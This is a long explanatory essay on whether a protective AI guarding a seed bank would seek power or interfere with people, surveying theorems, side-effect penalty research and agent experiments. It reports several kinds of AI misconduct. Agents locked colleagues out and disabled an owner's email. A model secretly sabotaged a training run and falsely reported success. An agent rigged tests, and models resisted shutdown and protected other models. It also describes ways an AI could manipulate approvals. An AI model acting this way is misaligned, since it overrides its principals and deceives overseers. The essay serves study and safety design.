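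The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states. Suppose an AI will end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does better by avoiding shutdown.

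Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments that meet certain symmetry conditions, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the rearrangements as the second. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthen the result for a small example environment, showing that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the rearrangements, up from at least half. They suggest that dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man would be optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

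The later paper also covers agents that accept any sufficiently good option instead of looking for the best. For the seed bank, this means a stopping point may not be enough. With a repair rate of 99.92%, the AI can meet the limit by leaving insiders alone, giving honest warnings, sending manipulative messages or turning flagged people away. It would have no reason to prefer any of these policies, and if it picked one at random, it would manipulate people or turn them away half the time. The owners would have to make leaving people alone the default whenever that meets the limit.

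### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. That conjecture would be the most relevant part for the curators, but the theorems don't prove it.

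Thorstad's objection to Krakovna and Kramar, that training doesn't produce goals at random, applies to these theorems too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most ways of rearranging these values would give a crime the highest one. But people don't get their values at random from their upbringing, so this doesn't show that someone who helps her was lucky to avoid becoming a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of rearrangements that rank a crime highest without making the person any more dangerous.

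This is a strong objection in the case of the seed bank. The rearrangements include AI systems that get the highest reward for warm seeds or for an empty building, but the owners aren't choosing among these at random. If they succeed in giving the AI the target of cold seeds, they can calculate what that target favors, as in the table of repair rates. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns mistakes in setting the target, and the theorems give no estimate of how often designers make them.

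Thorstad also shows that someone could manipulate the count. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most rearrangements. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and ignore how many there are. In the second case, it's unclear why the number of states available after avoiding shutdown should predict what the agent will do.

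Another objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because of other values such as fairness and the welfare of others. This objection doesn't apply to a local protector, which has no other values. Thorstad replies that modern AI systems need not be so single-minded. When told that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, the language model GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumors for research. That answer shows that the model recognized the problem, but a model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it would do.

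### Gallow on costs and chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing, and this distinction doesn't depend on the AI having other values. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind or accumulate resources first, since that would delay the milk. Even an AI that cares only about seeds has to consider whether trying to control people would lose more seeds than it saved.

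The milk example is an easier case than the seed bank because the job ends when the milk arrives. An AI that has to protect seeds for centuries has time to make up for the resources it uses early on to gain power. Gallow's argument shows that the benefits of control must make up for those resources, but over a long enough period a small yearly benefit could be enough.

Gallow does find that an AI with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The tendency to leave less to chance is the most relevant to the curators, because a locked vault is more predictable than one with a thousand visits a year.

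This tendency can be weak. Suppose an AI has three options. One guarantees a single outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two outcomes of its own. If the AI's desire for each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the guaranteed option is best about 37% of the time, rather than the 33% expected without bias. With only two options, the bias disappears. For an AI that wants only cold seeds, predictability is useful only if it improves the seeds' chance of survival.

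### Tarsney's partial defense

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea against Thorstad and Gallow. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A set that includes every lottery in another set can never be worse for an agent that maximizes expected utility. This covers some familiar cases, such as free information, which the agent can always ignore.

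Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In the proof, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or make one outcome more likely than the others, and which is better depends on what the agent wants. With four outcomes, the first option gives each remaining outcome a probability of 1/3, while the second gives the favored outcome 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

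| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favors one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tarsney describes the agent in the first row as easy to please. The seed bank's AI resembles it, since nearly every arrangement of the building is acceptable as long as the seeds survive. The AI needs to be able to rule out one bad outcome, and good repairs almost let it do that.

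Tarsney argues that the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. There are exceptions if the agent can already expect a very good result without that power, or if seeking it has severe drawbacks. With a repair rate of 99.92%, the AI expects the seeds to have a 99.9% chance of surviving the year. Complete control over everyone could raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points, so trying to gain control would not be worthwhile for that year's seeds if the attempt had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying them. This is the best answer to the fear that a modest target leads to unlimited ambition, but it depends on repairs working almost every time.

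### Faults that repair cannot fix

Some damage is irreversible, such as when a curator drops the only packet of a variety into a drain. Even if the AI repaired everything else perfectly, the bank would miss its limit if more than 1 fault in 1,250 were irreversible. Duplicates would make many of these losses repairable, but a sample that arrived this morning has no duplicate yet. For such a sample, the AI has to prevent the mistake or accept the risk. It might ask the curator to split the packet before doing anything else with it.

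Repair can also be too slow. With an average repair time of 5.2 hours, the AI would save the seeds from only about a third of faults that kill them within two hours. A long series of small disturbances can have the same effect as a fast one. Flint's program would recover from any single reset of its guess to 1, but if someone resets it after every ten passes, the guess never gets beyond 1.04. Feedback is too slow in such cases, so the AI needs some warning. It can sometimes get that warning without watching people. For example, if a heater turned on by accident could kill the seeds in two hours, the owners could install a weaker one that would take two days.

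Repair is less reliable when the fault also disables the means of repair. A technician who cuts the power to the main chiller may cut it to the spare as well, and a saboteur would do so deliberately. If one entry in 100,000 were malicious and every malicious entry succeeded, sabotage would cause 0.01 losses a year, ten times the owners' limit, however well the AI repaired accidents. Repair alone could keep the bank within that limit only if fewer than about one entry in 1.25 million were malicious.

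The owners could follow the IAEA's advice on spare parts and keep the spare chiller in a separate locked building. This would restrict insiders' access to the spare machine but not to the seeds. A duplicate collection under different management would protect the seeds better, because a person who could ruin one store would have no access to the other. Neither measure requires the AI to judge anyone's character. But somebody must still hold the keys to the spare, and better repairs can't remove the risk that person poses.

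Finally, repair can't satisfy an AI for which no level of loss is acceptable, because better repairs shrink the remaining gain from control but never bring it to zero. The owners may create such a target without meaning to, by asking the AI to keep the seeds safe forever. Even a 0.1% yearly risk leaves a collection only a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, so the AI will always have a reason to look for more ways to restrict people. Good repairs can be enough if the owners instead ask it to keep the yearly risk below a set limit.

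## The view that the answer depends on how the target is defined

People who hold the third view think the problem is treating every departure from one fixed state as damage. An AI with the target "seeds in the vault" has a reason to obstruct lawful withdrawals even if it gets better at repairs, because no repair can bring back a packet of barley that a breeder has planted. They think an AI with a better target could protect the seeds without obstructing anyone.

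They want to avoid *interference*, which means keeping a state as it was by preventing changes that others would properly have made. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind encountered this problem while working on a different one.

### The sushi belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop an agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list every vase in advance. At each step, the agent therefore receives

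r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state deviates from a *baseline* state, and β sets how much deviation matters. A robot told to make an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

An obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if nobody else changes anything. If other people are around, the agent is also penalized for their irreversible changes, so it gains by preventing them.

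The researchers demonstrated this in a small grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt, so it has no task-related reason to touch the dish.

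They compared the starting state with two other baselines. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. They also tried three measures of deviation from the baseline. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of access to all possible states, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility* is the change in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

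| Measure of deviation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone |
| Relative reachability | Took the dish | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone |
| Attainable utility | Took the dish | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone |

An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, so in two cases a penalty meant to make the agent careful caused it to take a customer's food.

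The same thing can happen at the seed bank. Suppose a packet is either in the vault or planted. While it is in the vault, both conditions are still possible, but a planted packet can never go back. Relative reachability averages the following amount over all states s:

max( R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0 )

Here R is 1 if s is reachable and 0 if it isn't. If the baseline is the starting state, a withdrawal removes access to one of the two states, so the penalty is 1/2. The AI can avoid this penalty by stopping the curator. If the baseline is inaction, the curator plants the packet in the comparison world too. The penalty is then 0 whether or not the AI stops the curator, so the AI gains nothing by interfering.

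The unreachability penalty avoided interference in the restaurant only because nothing the agent did could bring the starting state back, so it received the maximum penalty in every case. In the simplified seed bank, stopping the curator does preserve the starting state, so the same penalty would favor interference.

### What doing nothing means for a protector

The inaction baseline also has a drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another grid world, a belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under this baseline, most versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back, because the vase would have broken if they had done nothing. A seed bank's AI could likewise close a door that a curator had left ajar, collect its reward and open the door again. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting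 because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, at the moment the agent earns any reward for it.

The AI should leave alone a packet of seeds on its way to a breeder, as with the sushi, but rescue a box that a curator has forgotten in a warm corridor, as with the vase. In both cases a person has taken seeds out of the cold, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between them. In the experiments, the researchers distinguished the vase from the sushi by rewarding the agent for saving only the vase.

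A better baseline can help a local protector only to a limited extent. It removes interference caused by a badly designed penalty, but the seed bank's AI would interfere because of its main target. If its task is to keep seeds in the vault, it earns its reward by stopping the curator from taking them out. The owners still have to specify which changes it should prevent.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if an AI that runs the chillers does nothing, the seeds may die, so it would receive no penalty for carelessly ruining a few boxes that would have thawed without it.

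The researchers also tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference from the baseline didn't. All agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The starting-state baseline was therefore safer for the technicians, even though it led to interference in the restaurant.

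### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) develop the idea more rigorously. Their agent gets an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't put flowers in the vase later. But some future tasks also become impossible when somebody else eats the food, so the agent again has a reason to interfere.

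They define this reason formally. Take away the reward for the present task, leaving only the extra reward. The agent has an interference incentive if some course of action now earns more than a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, the world moves from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. Applied to the packet of barley, the agent has an interference incentive if

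F(vault) > (1 − γ) × F(planted)

where F is the probability that the future task requires the packet to be in that place, and γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, the AI gains by blocking the withdrawal unless tasks that need the barley planted are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it in the vault. The imbalance arises because the AI can always release the packet later but can never get it back.

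The researchers' remedy gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable under the baseline policy. If the curator would have taken the packet anyway, the agent gets no credit for tasks that need the packet in the vault. The researchers prove that, in any environment without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. On the sushi belt, the exact version of the agent interfered in every round without the baseline policy and never with it. A version that estimated its future options with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per round without the baseline policy and 0.05 times with it.

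This later work also rejects the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and adds no penalty for leaving the door open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the baseline policy from the beginning. To prevent offsetting, they suggest rewarding the agent for the desired state instead of for the act that brings it about. For example, the seed bank's owners would reward the AI for each hour that the store is cold rather than for each door it closes.

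Chance events remain a problem. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not intervene in the cases where the visitor would knock it over, and should avoid breaking it in the rest. The agent would need a way to identify which case it is in, and the researchers don't see how to arrange this outside a simulation. The seed bank's AI likewise can't identify which of a thousand visits would have ended in a fault.

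Later research still uses this approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because comparison with the starting state can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted a related penalty to language-model agents. It applies when an agent departs from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Their experiments examined an agent's own misconduct in coding tasks and games, so the best direct evidence on interference still comes from small grid worlds.

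### Leaving people's choices out of the score

A more direct approach is to train the AI as if it couldn't gain anything by influencing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* to what they call *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The seed bank's owners could treat the curators' behavior as delicate. They would only have to decide that the AI shouldn't use the curators as a means of keeping the seeds cold, without defining how a good curator behaves.

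The method removes the link from the AI's action to the curator's behavior. Without that link, there is no control incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it. The designers choose a default action, such as staying silent, and estimate what the curator would do in that case. They then score every other action as if the curator still behaved that way, but count the action's effects through the chillers in full.

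In the earlier example, the curator has left the inner door open and responds to an honest warning nine times out of ten, and the repair rate is 99%. Suppose that a false fire alarm always gets the door closed, and that starting the spare chiller early raises the repair rate to 99.5%.

| What the AI does | Real chance that the seeds survive | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 99% | 99% |
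| Gives an honest warning | 99.9% | 99% |
| Sounds a false fire alarm | 100% | 99% |
| Starts the spare chiller early | 99.5% | 99.5% |

An ordinary maximizer sounds the false alarm. An AI with the path-specific objective starts the chiller.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this, but the path-specific agent takes the long way because it is scored as if the person were still on the short way.

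The table shows one drawback of the method: the AI loses its reason to give honest warnings, even though these would prevent most of the losses. The owners could recover part of that benefit with a plain door buzzer that the AI cannot adjust.

The answer also depends on which variable the designers treat as delicate. If it is what the curator *decides*, the AI gains nothing by talking the curator out of a withdrawal, but it can still gain by locking the door, which keeps the packet in the vault whatever the curator has decided. The designers can prevent this only if the delicate variable also includes whether the curator can carry out the decision.

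### Influence that nobody intended

An AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Suppose the spare chiller makes the vault so cold that curators hurry through their checks or stop coming. The AI isn't trying to drive them away, but it has no reason to avoid doing so, because its score doesn't reflect the effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that it is seldom harmed unless somebody is trying to harm it. They know of no way to prove this in general.

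Their second experiment simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an incentive to influence people more broadly, by how the world responds to the system rather than by what the system models during training. By that definition, an AI whose cold vault reliably keeps some visitors away could have such an incentive even if it never models the curators.

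The method also needs a causal diagram of the building and an estimate of what people would have done under the default action. Experiments can't settle that estimate beyond a single step, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A good simulation of the curators would require detailed records of their behavior, and the owners might have adopted the method to avoid collecting such records.

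### Allowing authorized changes

The simplest repair is to change the target to "no unauthorized change". Neither a withdrawal ordered by the depositor nor a decision to close the bank then counts as a failure. The yearly hazard, as the AI measures it, falls from 0.0302 to 0.0102, and the AI no longer has a reason to obstruct a closure.

This is the most useful change the owners could make to the wording, but the AI's score now depends on what people approve:

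protector's action → insider's approval → whether the change counts as authorized → utility

The AI can gain by persuading people to approve losses. Suppose it asks every curator to sign a form accepting that seeds may spoil during a visit. If the signatures turned 92% of the losses from insiders into authorized losses, the AI would meet the owners' limit of 0.1% a year, even though the seeds would die as often as before.

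The AI can also persuade people not to request visits. Each visit still adds about 0.00001 to the expected unauthorized losses, so talking the curators out of 100 visits a year would reduce those losses by 0.001, which equals the owners' entire limit. Every withdrawal would have the proper approval, and the records wouldn't show the requests people decided not to make.

### Manipulated consent

Approval is a weak safeguard if people give it without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when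 they were short of time, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit instead of trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way.

The usual way to reduce fatigue from approval requests is to ask less often. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a setting that always allows an action quietly widens what the user trusts the agent with. A curator who clicked "always allow" for moving boxes between shelves may not expect the AI to move them to a locked room.

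Reading each request carefully isn't enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action, and cites work showing that what a user approves can differ from what the agent then does. At the seed bank, ten curators might each approve removing a tenth of a packet without any of them agreeing to empty it.

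These failures can happen without manipulation, but an AI that gains from approval could exploit them, for example by sending its requests late on a Friday. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that AI agents instructed to influence an approver could turn rejections into approvals, although the approvers were other AI systems rather than people.

Training methods can narrow the problem without removing it. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent one action at a time, partly on an overseer's approval. It proves that the agent has no incentive to control later states, but still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action.

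*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out three conditions an AI must meet for people's instructions to protect them. The paper considers only the instruction to shut down, but the conditions carry over to other approvals. The AI must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever someone tells it to. It must ensure that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they order a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. It must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down never leaves people worse off than some neutral level.

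Caution deals with a kind of manipulation that involves no false statements. An AI could let the manual controls for the chillers fall out of use until nobody remembered how to work them. The owners would then be right not to switch it off, since the seeds would die, so an obedient AI with vigilant owners would keep running. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets all three conditions does people no harm on average, but they admit that it could still manipulate people in other ways, for example by curing cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

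The conditions are hard to check. Both vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the people concerned, and designers who could specify that exactly would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt also examine *causal indifference*, a path-specific objective that ignores any influence the AI has on the instruction. Unlike the utility indifference of Soares and colleagues, it gives the AI a reason to prepare for being switched off. However, it gives the AI no reason to tell people what they need to know.

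The owners' best reply is therefore to keep the AI from writing the request for approval itself. They could write a fixed form that states which packet is leaving, who asked for it and how many duplicates exist, filled in from records the AI can't edit. During training, they could score the AI as if people always responded to the form alone. The AI could still choose when to ask, unless the owners set the timing too.

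### Conflicting orders, stolen badges and authorized mistakes

The definition of "authorized" also has to cover cases where people disagree. Suppose a depositor orders a box back while the bank's director has frozen all withdrawals. An AI with the target "no unauthorized change" can meet it by keeping the box where it is, because that isn't a change. It would resolve every dispute by leaving things in the vault, which is still interference, on a smaller scale.

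*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how AI agents handle competing claims. It gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as a locked file or a meeting room. The agents were technically able to stop the other task, but that didn't establish who owned it or whether anyone had authorized them to stop it. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other one failed. A sentence asking agents not to affect existing work reduced deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points, while explicit permission to stop other processes raised it by 7.7 points. The wording of the instructions therefore influenced the agents' behavior but didn't fully determine it. These agents were trying to complete tasks, whereas an AI protecting a place would more often be trying to keep things as they are.

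The owners could rank the claims in advance. At Svalbard, for example, the depositor still owns the box. Where the ranking gives no answer, the AI can hold the box and tell both parties, as long as the owners name someone other than the AI to decide and set a deadline so that the AI can't win the dispute by waiting.

The word "authorized" is also ambiguous when a thief carries a curator's badge. If it means that the badge reader accepted the badge, the AI has no reason to stop the thief. If it means that the real badge holder wants the withdrawal, the AI has to identify the person at the door, so it again has a use for cameras and records of how each curator walks and talks. It would also tend to refuse too often, because under this target it is not penalized for turning away a real curator.

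A narrower check would provide most of the protection. Before any withdrawal that would be hard to reverse, the bank could ask the depositor to confirm through a separate channel, using contact details that a badge doesn't give access to. The bank wouldn't have to judge anyone's character or habits. The check wouldn't stop a thief who had also taken over the depositor's account, or an insider who colluded with the depositor's staff. The owners would have to accept that risk or keep a duplicate elsewhere, because an AI told to eliminate the risk would have a reason to keep adding checks.

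Authorized mistakes are the hardest case, because the new target gives the AI too little reason to act. Suppose a curator signs out the last packet of a variety, believing that another bank holds a copy, but that copy died last winter. The AI would have resisted if its target were still "seeds in the vault", but with "no unauthorized change" as its target, it has no reason even to mention that the copy is dead.

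If the owners add a reward for preventing mistakes, the AI has to judge which authorized decisions are mistaken, which again gives it a reason to argue with the curators. A fixed duty to inform avoids this. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests for permission show whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when it can't. The bank's form could state that no duplicate exists, and the bank could hold the packet for a day in case the curator reconsiders. After that, the AI would have to release the packet, even if it calculated that the curator was wrong.

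## What AI agents have done to others with legitimate access

How much the seed bank's owners need these safeguards depends partly on what existing AI systems do when people get in their way. An AI *agent* today is usually a language model that can act through tools, such as by running programs, editing files or sending email. Researchers have put such agents into simulated workplaces, and a few agents have caused trouble for real people. Usually somebody was an obstacle to a task the agent was trying to finish. Cases where an agent was guarding something are rarer but more similar to the seed bank.

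### Three agents on one server

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment on what agents do when others with equal rights keep undoing their work. Three copies of one model shared a server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Their instructions were incompatible, and none started with any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

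Agents of every model soon assumed the others' changes were deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access, much as the seed bank's AI might cancel a curator's badge. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way.

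The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. A curator locked out of the seed bank overnight would still have lost that night's access, even if a truce came in the morning. An agent may also consider a lockout even when the others have a right to be there. In its reasoning, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" from revoking access against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

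Some truces between agents left out the users who had assigned the work. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losing agents conceded, abandoning what their own users had asked for.

The other parties in this experiment were agents rather than people, and the researchers had made it impossible for all three to succeed, whereas the AI and the curators at the seed bank usually have compatible aims. The agents were also guarding their own progress on a task rather than a place entrusted to them. Still, they treated one another as intruders, even though they had equal rights to the server and nobody had told them to keep anyone out.

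### A lockout and the case against it

An AI locked a startup's cofounder out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). The November 2026 LessWrong post argues that an agent that objects to a request should stop, explain that it can't continue, and leave any further step, such as banning an account, to the company that provides the AI. It also argues that a *destructive refusal*, in which the agent itself acts against the user, is almost never justified.

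One of hadad's reasons is that an agent trained to sabotage users it disapproves of may do so in cases its designers didn't intend. Another is that attackers could exploit this behavior by planting a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. A false alarm could also lock a hospital's medical records during an operation. Serious criminals can isolate their AI so that it has nothing to lock, which would leave most of the burden on legitimate users.

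Planted evidence is a real danger for a seed bank, because a thief could frame the technician who keeps the chillers running as a saboteur and get the AI to bar them. But hadad's rule is hard to apply to a system that operates the doors, because refusing to open one is a lockout. The owners could avoid this problem by installing doors that open for any valid badge without the AI's help. The AI could then decline to assist a suspicious withdrawal and report it, and the curator could still get in.

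### Guarding something against its owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, connected them to chat servers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else who dealt with it was a non-owner.

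In one case, someone other than an agent's owner pressed it to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so, with that person's approval, it disabled its entire email set-up. This left its owner without working email, and the agent didn't reliably check whether the secret was gone.

The agent may simply have obeyed whoever was talking to it, although it looks as if it protected the secret at its owner's expense. The person whose secret it was had asked for the deletion and accepted the drastic version. Other cases in the study support this reading, since agents followed non-owners' instructions, disclosed sensitive information, and were vulnerable to people who impersonated an owner. A seed bank's AI with this weakness would be more likely to open the vault for a persuasive visitor than to lock the curators out.

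The agents resisted some attempts at manipulation and showed little inclination to run things themselves. Even an agent whose owner had told it to act autonomously usually asked people for detailed instructions, perhaps partly because the software for scheduling its own work often failed. The twenty researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

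An experiment by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), is closer to the seed bank, because the agent had a reason to keep something as it was. The researchers placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was planning a training run to remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection. Old messages showed that the agent had objected twice that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent. The project lead had overruled the agent, restricted its right to post, and scheduled the run.

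Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In the example described at length, it made the training ineffective, reported a routine success, and admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions. The lead was entitled to make the change, so this was interference, as in the sushi belt example.

Eleven other models also had 20 runs each. Kimi K2.6 intervened once in secret and 10 times openly. The other ten never intervened in secret, but each intervened openly in 2 to 13 runs. Together, the twelve models intervened in 100 of 240 runs and told the team in 88 of those. Open intervention usually meant putting a hold on the run or changing its files, which a project lead who knows about it can undo.

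These figures don't estimate how often agents interfere in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample is also small: Opus 4.7 intervened in 2 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

The researchers had written the agents' objection into the old messages, so the experiment tests whether an agent will act on a protective aim it has been given, not whether it would develop one. This is little reassurance to the owners of the seed bank, who deliberately give their AI a protective aim.

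In another of these simulations, the agent worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing the company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead the investors and refused only when he asked it to falsify a record of board approval. In another run, it passed information to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors not to rely on the founder's figures, although he had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve of the agent protecting investors from its own user, but a seed bank's AI that behaved this way could also write to depositors whenever it mistook a lawful closure for a fraud.

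Agents may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either is right, the owners of a seed bank shouldn't count on a second AI to report that the first is resisting shutdown.

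### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether models let people switch them off. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they gave thirteen models a list of math problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

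An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its current task lowered its rate to 67%. It still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. At that rate, a protector that technicians switched off once a week would resist about once a year.

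Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these results, because they come from a single task in which continuing did no real harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The first point doesn't reassure the seed bank's owners, who want the AI to stop even though nobody expects a catastrophe. The second is more reassuring, since it suggests that owners can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model.

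Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* uses its own version of the test to examine why models resisted, and reports what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 1,000 episodes of each variant.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
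| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

The first figure is low because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or to look at a file first. They also gave o3 and o4-mini the clarified instructions and found no resistance in 500 episodes. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers accept that resistance might return in a modified test.

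They conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter on the post replied that the model's reasoning was worrying because it had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and designers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that such reasoning might lead to. One of the researchers answered that the results can be explained by the model resisting shutdown because it would prevent the specific task it has. The results don't require a general tendency toward self-preservation, but they don't rule one out.

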